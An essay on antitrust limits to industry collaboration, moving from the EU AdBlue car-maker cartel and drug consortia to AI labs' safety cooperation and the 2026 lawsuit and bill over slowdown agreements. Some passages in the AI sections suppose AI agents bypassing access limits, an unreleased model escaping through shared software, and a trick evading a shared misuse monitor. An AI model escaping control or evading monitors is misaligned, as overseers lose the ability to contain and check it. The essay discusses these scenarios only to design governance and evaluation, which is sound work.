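Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue from a separate tank. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) held regular technical meetings about this system. According to the Polish text of the European Commission's summary of its decision, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), they agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small tanks in Europe. These would hold enough AdBlue for 10,000 kilometres, which for most manufacturers meant 8 to 10 litres.

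An agreement on tank size sounds harmless. But the size of the tank and the distance between refills determine how much AdBlue a car can use on average:

$$\frac{8\text{ to }10\text{ litres}}{10{,}000\text{ km}}=0.8\text{ to }1.0\text{ litres per }1{,}000\text{ km}$$

A car that used 1.5 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres to clean its exhaust better would empty a 10-litre tank after about 6,700 kilometres. Its maker would have to fit a bigger tank or ask drivers to refill more often. The companies knew that using more AdBlue could clean the exhaust beyond the legal requirement in some real driving conditions, and they signalled to one another that they wouldn't try. They also exchanged the tank sizes, ranges and expected consumption of individual models.

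The engineers had respectable reasons to want small tanks, which save weight, fuel and space. The companies never carried out the plan. Their tanks stayed much larger than the ones they had discussed, and on 1 October 2014 they confirmed that they couldn't agree on a uniform size. They still broke EU law, which treats an agreement to limit technical development as illegal by its object, even if no car polluted more as a result.

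EACCNY's *Antitrust*, a business group's repost of the Commission's announcement, gives the fines.

| Company | Reduction for cooperating | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Daimler | 100% | None (it avoided about €727 million) |
| Volkswagen group | 45% | €502 million |
| BMW | None | €373 million |

The fines totalled about €875 million. The Commission reduced each company's fine by 10% for settling and by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It dropped a related charge about filters for petrol cars for lack of evidence. It found no sign that the companies had coordinated the illegal software that some manufacturers used to cheat emission tests.

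The investigation began because Daimler confessed in December 2015, more than a year after the conduct ended. Consortium members who don't realise they have done anything wrong won't confess, so authorities may miss such cases. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* accepts only that the discussions involved "excessive transparency", and calls the case uncharted territory for antitrust law. BMW has an interest in describing the case that way, but an engineer in one of those meetings could easily have agreed.

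Internal emails can be much more revealing than minutes. heise's *Dieselgate* reports an employee's warning to colleagues that nobody wanted to tell US environmental authorities the "true motivation" for limiting the dose. If members are preparing one explanation for themselves and another for the regulator, an auditor needs almost no other evidence that the boundary has failed.

The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department to the companies, also listed eight kinds of cooperation that the department saw no reason to act against. The companies could standardise the opening of the AdBlue tank so that any bottle or pump would fit. They could develop dosing software together, because each company set it up separately for its own cars. They could agree joint specifications for parts, because these set minimum requirements that any company could exceed.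 They could plan the supply of AdBlue if they shared their expected demand only in anonymous, combined form. They could also prepare a joint position on future laws, as long as they didn't use it to coordinate what they sold.

### When the minimum becomes the maximum

In both cases, the companies allegedly or admittedly had an understanding not to do better than the law required. Such an understanding is tempting because exceeding the legal minimum costs money, and the first company to do it shows customers and regulators that the others could too.

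A drug safety consortium could make the same mistake. Suppose five companies agree on a blood test for monitoring patients' livers during trials. This standard is useful as long as each company is free to do more. Then one of them finds a better but more expensive test, and the others ask it to leave the test out of its next application because the FDA might start requiring it from everyone. They haven't discussed a price or a molecule, so they haven't broken the usual rules on banned topics, but they have agreed to give patients less protection than one of them was ready to offer.

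In June 2025 Dina Kallay, a US Justice Department official, warned that the department was watching for "product-fixing", in which competitors coordinate the features of their products instead of the prices. Calsyn, Culley and colleagues (2025) report in *DOJ Antitrust Division Warns About "Product-Fixing" Risk* that Kallay named private consortia as one place where it can happen. Kallay distinguished product-fixing from setting standards, which can help competition if companies are free to ignore the standard, no group dominates the process, and the procedures are public.

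Kallay's warning came in a speech, and American courts have not always been so strict. One court held that macaroni makers broke the law per se when they agreed to use an inferior blend of wheat. But in 2019 a federal court in California refused to apply the per se rule to claims that German car makers had exchanged sensitive technical data and agreed to use only certain technical solutions. Calsyn and colleagues say courts generally apply the rule of reason to standards, even when a group ignores all three of Kallay's conditions. An agreement can still fail under that rule. The Supreme Court used it to condemn, without much difficulty, dentists' joint refusal to send X-rays to insurers.

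### Do research ventures go with collusion?

Two statistical studies looked for collusion across many US research ventures. Both relied on ventures that companies had notified under the NCRPA.

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014) examined the market shares of companies in joint research ventures. These companies should gain share from outsiders if the research makes them more efficient, and lose it if the venture helps them raise prices together. The study found signs of collusion among direct competitors linked through several ventures at once, but found that ventures between companies that didn't compete improved efficiency.

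Sovinsky (2022) examined how a US policy change that gave cartel members more reason to confess affected companies' decisions to join research ventures. The change made collusion riskier but didn't alter the scientific benefits of joint research, so companies that wanted only those benefits should have kept joining at the same rate. But companies in industries including telecommunications, semiconductors and oil refining became less likely to join, which suggests that some had been joining partly to collude.

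Neither study covers drug consortia or can show what members said to one another. Market shares would also be slow to reveal a problem in the drug industry, where early research can take more than ten years to affect sales. But the result about overlapping ventures is relevant here, because the same large drug companies belong to many of the same consortia. Someone who checks each consortium separately could miss how often two rivals meet.

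### Sharing that never happened

The International Center for Law & Economics argues that unclear antitrust rules do the most harm by leading companies to narrow, delay or abandon collaborations. Its recent examples are AI companies that say they don't know what they are allowed to share. It also notes that drug companies increasingly rely on alliances and that bringing a new drug to market costs more than $1.3 billion on average. These facts explain why drug companies want to collaborate, but they aren't evidence that antitrust law has stopped them.

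Contreras and Vertinsky quote an Institute of Medicine summary that lists antitrust law, privacy and conflicts of interest among the concerns that can inhibit precompetitive work. Much of the evidence is similar testimony from people who run collaborations or would otherwise benefit from looser or clearer rules. The testimony may still be true, since a company knows better than anyone why it dropped a project, but its account is usually the only one available.

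The American Antitrust Institute (2026) says the claim that enforcement deters good collaborations is unsubstantiated. It notes that collaborations are common, enforcement actions are rare, and customers have no reason to sue over a collaboration that helps them. Rivals that simply lose business to a better product usually can't win a lawsuit. The Institute thinks the authorities are more likely to miss a harmful collaboration than to punish a good one.

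Companies may still be afraid, despite these good reasons not to be. A company lawyer may be blamed for a lawsuit but get no credit for a discovery, and so will advise caution. The institute also argues that sensible wrongdoers would collude in secret rather than through a formal, written collaboration. This overlooks people who start with a proper purpose and drift into collusion, as the German car makers seem to have done.

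A consortium could collect better evidence itself by logging every proposal that members drop on legal advice, then asking an outside lawyer to review a sample a year later. If the lawyer would have approved most of the sample, the members are being too careful.

### What an auditor should look for

The auditor should be independent of every member and see four sets of records.

- In the minutes, look for agenda items with no link to the project, and for any suggestion that members should wait for one another, do no more than the standard requires or leave something out of their own submissions to a regulator. Check a sample of emails from the same weeks, since people are less guarded in them.
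- In the membership records, look for applicants the group refused or expelled, how long it took to answer them, and whether it applied the same conditions to its founders. List the other consortia in which the same companies meet.
- In the project lists, look for work that members narrowed, delayed or abandoned, and ask who wanted the change and why. Check whether members received results before outsiders did, and whether any standard the group adopted leaves companies free to exceed it.
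- In members' own research budgets, compare spending and the number of independent approaches for several years before and after the consortium began, using similar diseases as a control. These figures are competitively sensitive, so each company should give them privately to the auditor, who should tell the group only whether independent research has fallen more than expected.

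## Which practices AI labs could adopt

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, compete as hard as drug companies do and face some common dangers. A trick that gets one lab's model to help with a cyberattack may work on its rivals' models too. The labs already exchange a little safety information, but outsiders can see few of the rules they follow. Since September 2026, four of them have faced a lawsuit that describes their cooperation as a conspiracy.

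### What the labs share now

AI labs' main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to share information voluntarily. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the agreement works. Outsiders therefore can't tell what it forbids or compare it with a drug consortium's scope clause.

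The Forum's caution about antitrust law is better documented. One of its concerns is distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to a large number of questions. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, 2026) quotes testimony from the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole. He said that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Much of the industry also does not belong to the Forum, including Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and all start-ups.

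In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. They tested only public models, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, which cites an argument that antitrust worries may discourage labs from testing unreleased ones. Apart from any antitrust worries, the two companies had a commercial reason to keep unreleased models from each other. Anyone could already buy access to the public models, so the tests disclosed about as much to a competitor as a joint study of a drug already on the market would.

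In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also formed a consortium of companies, universities and other groups to work on AI safety. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. Such a contract can settle who owns inventions and what stays confidential, but it doesn't exempt anyone from antitrust law. ProMarket also mentions plans for a centre where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would share information about security threats.

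### The antitrust dispute of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that rivals would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

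On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they are asking for triple damages and an order to stop (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They say the people harmed are those who pay for the products (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

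The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or minutes, and rely on what executives said in public. They don't claim that the safety fears are fake. They cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead anyway as proof of intent. Several chief executives can say they favour a slower pace without agreeing to one, and companies can spend weeks on joint safety work without promising to slow down. But the complaint shows the danger of asking for permission in public and then not waiting for the answer, whereas the makers of COVID-19 antibodies asked the Justice Department before going ahead.

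Officials were skeptical of the waiver. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against withdrawing the old collaboration guidelines, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says that companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which would go further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

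Congress had been considering the question since before the essay. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill. In July a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced a separate bill. Congress had not enacted any exemption when the subscribers sued.

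Most of the antitrust experts whose answers the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published in November opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One wanted labs that request a business review letter to get a prompt answer, and another suggested leaving safety to a standard-setting body. The Trump administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, but by August the antitrust agencies had issued no guidance on AI. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already give labs more room to coordinate than the debate over an exemption suggests. The drug industry's experience supports Miller's view on joint research but offers much less guidance on agreements to slow AI development.

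### Written limits, publication and notice

Labs could copy the drug consortia's rules against sharing prices, costs and launch plans almost word for word. A lab that knows when its rival will release a model can time its own release or change its prices in response, and researchers don't need the release date to compare safety tests.

The ban on compound-specific data is harder to copy. A drug consortium can develop a test for kidney damage using chemicals already known to be toxic. AI researchers can develop a test on public models, but new models may fail in new ways, so they eventually have to run it on the newest ones to check that it still works. An AI consortium therefore can't exclude information about members' unreleased models, and has to decide who may test them and who may see the results.

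AI labs would also need to adapt the consortia's practice of publishing results. A liver test works just as well after publication, but an AI test may not, because its questions can end up in the text that companies use to train later models, which then score well without being any safer. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards also helps people who want to misuse the model. Labs could publish their methods and overall results but leave a reserve of secret questions with an independent evaluator. They could also withhold the details of a flaw for a fixed period while companies repair it. Every developer with the same flaw should get the warning on the same day, including those outside the consortium, so that members don't get a head start.

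Public notice under the NCRPA would need the least change. Labs could sign one agreement covering the kinds of exchange they expect, notify the government once, and then act within minutes when something goes wrong. The Forum's members have already signed an information-sharing agreement. Just Security argues that notification will generally be unavailable to AI researchers, because they need fast, informal exchanges and formal contracts often don't suit them. That is a good objection to signing a contract for every exchange, which a single agreement would make unnecessary. For research within its scope, a notice would limit the damages in a private suit like *Buist* to the actual loss, but it would not protect a secret side agreement to delay a product.

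### Committees and lawyers

The FDA brings both a neutral vote and knowledge to a drug consortium's committee, because it sees each company's safety data before a drug goes on sale. No American agency can require AI companies to share such data before they release a model. A 2026 executive order called for a government review in the 30 days before release, but the review is voluntary. A government scientist on an AI steering committee might therefore know much less about the newest models than the company scientists do, and might depend on their companies for access.

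Outside seats would still be worth having. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A lab could also use a committee for its own advantage in smaller ways, such as steering it away from a test that the lab's model fails. Outsiders should hold most of the votes on which tests to adopt and which results to publish, while each company keeps the right to refuse access to its own unreleased model. At least one seat should go to a small developer, because a $2 million test that Google can easily afford could ruin a start-up. The committee should also publish the proposals it rejects, which the drug consortia mostly don't do.

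Just Security reports that AI labs' in-house lawyers don't find the law clear enough to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies, and that slow legal reviews discourage busy researchers from asking. Adding a lawyer to every conversation would make this worse. It would be better for lawyers to approve a standard incident form in advance. The form could ask what the model did, which safeguard failed, how to reproduce the problem and how to fix it, with no space for the company's plans. Researchers could then send the form without asking anyone, and consult a lawyer only about something it doesn't cover.

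Formal meetings would also need a monitor who understands how companies train models. A competition lawyer may not realize that a remark like "the problem went away when we made the last stage of training longer" could give competitors valuable information.

### Brokers, shared monitors and old data

Honest brokers would suit AI labs well. The European Lead Factory could test a compound under a code number, and an evaluator can similarly test a model by sending it questions and scoring the answers. The model should stay on its owner's computers, because a thief who copied its weights would have the entire product. The evaluator should give members only the scores, not the full answers, because a lab can train its own model on a rival model's answers, whereas nobody can make a rival's molecule from a toxicity score.

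Averaging the scores won't hide much when so few companies build the most advanced models, because each lab can subtract its own score and estimate the others'. The old five-contributor rule for price surveys would block most such averages. The evaluator could instead give each lab only its own score and compare it with a standard the group has already published.

A broker could also help to catch distillation. Just Security lists clues that companies might share, such as network addresses, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text, and identical texts always produce the same hash. An account that looks ordinary to one lab may look suspicious once a broker finds matching accounts at three others. But if the labs also hashed account names, one of them could submit the names of potential customers to see which matched a rival's accounts.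 The Lead Factory's designers worried about the same kind of fishing for information. To guard against this, the broker should report a match only when both labs have already flagged the account, and should check a sample of the flags.

Federated learning could help labs to build a shared monitor, a small program that reads conversations and picks out attempts at, say, making a biological weapon. Each lab would train it on its own users' conversations, which never leave its computers. Pooling would also make it easier to measure how well the monitor works. Suppose four labs each have 50 confirmed attempts, and the monitor catches 80% of them. The standard error of that rate for one lab, and for all four together, is

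$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{50}}\approx 0.057\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{200}}\approx 0.028$$

One lab alone could say only that the true rate is probably between 69% and 91%. Together, the labs could narrow that range to between 74% and 86%, and each would need to send the broker only two counts.

The main drawback is that one trick might then get past every lab's monitor at once. Labs should keep their own monitors running alongside the shared one, much as MELLODDY's members kept a private part of their model. They should also avoid using the method to train their main products together, because that would be joint production and would eliminate much of the competition between them.

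Drug companies often began by sharing old or low-value data, and of their practices this one would suit AI labs least. An old toxicity study is still informative because human livers haven't changed since the 1990s, but an AI model from two years ago may be too weak to attempt the behaviour that now worries researchers. Labs could start by sharing test methods, models already on sale and incidents they have fixed. An incident should become shareable once the lab has fixed it, perhaps after a few weeks, rather than the years that drug companies sometimes waited.

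### When a safety finding is also a recipe

Drug research consortia want their members to make better products sooner. Some people who work on AI safety want AI development to slow down, at least for a while, but a safety finding can help whoever reads it develop AI faster.

Researchers began training models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make AI systems do what people want, and this training became a basic step in building commercial chatbots. Safety tests can also produce commercially useful techniques. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, an evaluator has to get the best possible performance out of it, and a rival could use the same techniques to get more out of its own model.

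In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after seeing Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

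Drug consortia sort information by whether sharing it would harm its owner or competition between the members. Information that makes every lab's models stronger might pass both tests. A competition lawyer could even count sharing it as a benefit, since customers would get better products sooner. But a lab's safety staff might consider publishing it the most dangerous thing the consortium could do. An AI consortium therefore also needs to ask whether someone could use each item to build a more capable model.

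METR's assessment is one possible model for handling the items for which the answer is yes. METR saw the evidence, the public got the conclusion, and the company kept its methods private. eTOX's confidential tier split records in a similar way, but the AI version has greater drawbacks because other scientists can't check METR's estimate without the redacted evidence, and a company could describe an embarrassing result as dangerous to publish.

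Labs should have to justify each redaction, as drug companies now must when EMA releases their trial reports. A reviewer who doesn't work for any of the labs could read each proposed redaction and publish how many were accepted and refused. The reviewer would need to know enough about training models to recognise a weak justification, and many people with that knowledge work for the labs or hope to. The consortium could pay reviewers well and bar them from joining a member lab for a year or two afterwards.

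Some findings would be too sensitive to share even with the evidence removed. If the important fact is that a certain kind of training works, stating the conclusion gives away the method. The finding's owner could then share it only with any authority that needs to know.

### A scope clause for a joint evaluation

Suppose five labs want to measure how often AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, get around limits on what they may access. They hire an independent evaluator. Their agreement might state its purpose this way: "The members will develop tests of whether AI agents bypass limits on their access to computer systems, and will publish the methods and the results for released models." The agreement would then sort the information.

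| Information | Inside the project? | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Yes, if the reviewer finds they wouldn't help build stronger models | Everyone, except for a reserve of secret questions |
| Incident reports | Yes, on the standard form | Members and other affected developers at once; the public after repairs or 90 days |
| Results on released models | Yes | Everyone, on the same day |
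| Results on unreleased models | Only through the evaluator | The model's owner |
| Training methods | No, unless the owner offers one and the reviewer clears it | Everyone, if cleared |
| Release dates | No | Nobody |
| Prices | No, apart from the project's own costs | Nobody |

The agreement should also say, "Each member decides alone when to train, release, limit or withdraw a model, and may always do more than the tests require." It should add, "Nothing in this agreement delays a warning to an authority or to anyone in danger."

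The row on unreleased models is hard to put into practice, because anyone who hears that a lab has booked the evaluator for the first week of March can guess that a release is coming. The evaluator could instead hold a test week every month, let each lab submit several models or none, and tell nobody which labs took part. A lab that can't wait for the next test week might still have to pay for a private test outside the project.

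If the evaluator discovers that an unreleased model escaped through a flaw in software that all five labs use, it can warn everyone about the software without mentioning the model. This is easier for AI labs than for drug companies, because a warning about liver damage in a current trial is hard to separate from the drug that caused it. But a warning that a model can now break into a well-defended network reveals that some lab has such a model, and with only a few candidates, the other labs may guess which one. In that case, the evaluator should first tell the lab that owns the model and any government body responsible for handling the danger, and let that body decide how widely to share the warning.

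A researcher might also want to tell the group that a change in training halved the escapes. The method could make every member's agents safer, so a flat ban on sharing it would be a mistake. But it could also make the agents better at following long instructions, which customers would pay for. The researcher should therefore send it to the reviewer before describing it to anyone else. If the reviewer clears it, the owner can publish it openly.

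Finally, after seeing poor results, someone asks whether the other labs would hold back their next models until those models pass. The chair should stop the discussion, because the question is no longer about research.

### Agreements to slow down

A lab that delays its own model after reading the results has made an independent decision. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety, which a company can do without asking its rivals. It is also lawful for several labs to read the same results and each decide to wait, though each should record its reasons. But if they promise one another to wait, they are agreeing to limit what they sell.

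Some public statements can be read either as a statement of policy or as an offer. For example, Lawfare reports that Anthropic has said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The *Buist* complaint treats similar statements as offer and acceptance.

The drug consortia's rules offer no model for an agreement among AI labs to delay or limit their products. The consortia's published agreements covered the production of maps, tests and data, and none allowed members to delay or limit one another's drugs. The closest precedent is the German car makers' agreement on small tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. The car makers limited a safeguard, whereas the labs would be limiting the dangerous product. That difference matters morally, but American courts may give it little weight.

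The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court replied that exempting dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal" of the Sherman Act. Even Just Security, which favours more legal room, accepts that a coordinated limit on releases could look like a restraint on output, which may be illegal per se. It also accepts that public safety arguments do badly under the rule of reason.

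O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, looks for a way to avoid this problem. Courts have sometimes been more lenient with professional ethics codes that correct a market failure and don't directly affect prices or output. One court declined to hold a medical association's rule against working with chiropractors illegal per se. A professional body of AI engineers might similarly forbid its members to build unsafe AI, on the ground that customers can't judge safety for themselves. O'Keefe claims only that there is a reasonable argument for applying the rule of reason, not that the code would be upheld under it.

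The argument seems weak for the agreements that lab leaders now have in mind. A pause affects output. O'Keefe also notes that the benefits must reach customers, while the worst AI risks fall on everyone else. The argument also depends partly on engineers having no financial interest in the rule, which is hard to say of lab employees who own shares in their companies. A voluntary safety standard with fair procedures is easier to defend.

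### Should the law give them more room?

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, treats research collaboration separately from agreements to slow AI. It would let companies share information and help each other address listed risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI that escapes human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they notified the Justice Department first.

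In either case, a company facing a lawsuit would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the conduct had another purpose. A company that receives information would need internal controls on how that information is used. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

The bill's safeguards are weaker for agreements to delay than they first appear. Its protection for information exchange excludes price fixing, market division, boycotts and exchanges of prices and costs, but the bill doesn't repeat these exclusions for agreements to delay. The companies must give notice, but they don't have to wait for an answer, and the notice would be secret, unlike one under the NCRPA. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay. A drug consortium's lawyer would want an end date, a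 public summary and a rule that lets any company leave.

The case for the bill is that one lab can't solve some problems alone. Meserole testified that distillation had helped foreign developers cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. If one lab restricts a powerful new model to trusted partners and its competitor releases a similar one to everybody, a foreign developer can copy the competitor's. A lab that wanted to give the government 90 days to examine a model might also fear losing customers to a rival that gave only 30. Lawfare argues that even the chance of antitrust enforcement can deter cautious companies from collaborating, in a field where competition already rewards cutting corners. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but Congress still found it necessary to pass a law the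 next year.

Agency guidance doesn't stop private lawsuits like *Buist*, so the experts who prefer guidance to an exemption would leave the labs exposed to them. Support for guidance is broad, though. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked the agencies for advice specifically on AI safety and security.

Critics of an antitrust exemption also have a good case. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Ferguson worried that regulations would keep new companies out while an exemption let the existing ones cooperate. One of the Chamber's experts said industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Much of the evidence that antitrust law has stopped useful work comes from the labs and their lawyers. A Just Security article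 by people who had helped with the bill concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also be to blame.

The labs could adopt most of the drug companies' practices for joint research without a new law. They have yet to show that a consortium with a clear scope clause, properly notified to the antitrust agencies, would be too slow or too risky. They could test this by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. A narrow statute protecting the exchange of information about attacks and incidents would add some legal certainty and do little harm to competition.

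Agreements to delay are different because careful drafting can't turn them into research. If a delay is necessary, a government can order one. Amodei's November proposals include a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Companies may generally lobby for such a law together, and once it passed they would only have to obey it. An official would decide when the wait ended, rather than the companies that might profit from extending it. Ferguson's objection would still apply if only the largest labs could afford to comply.
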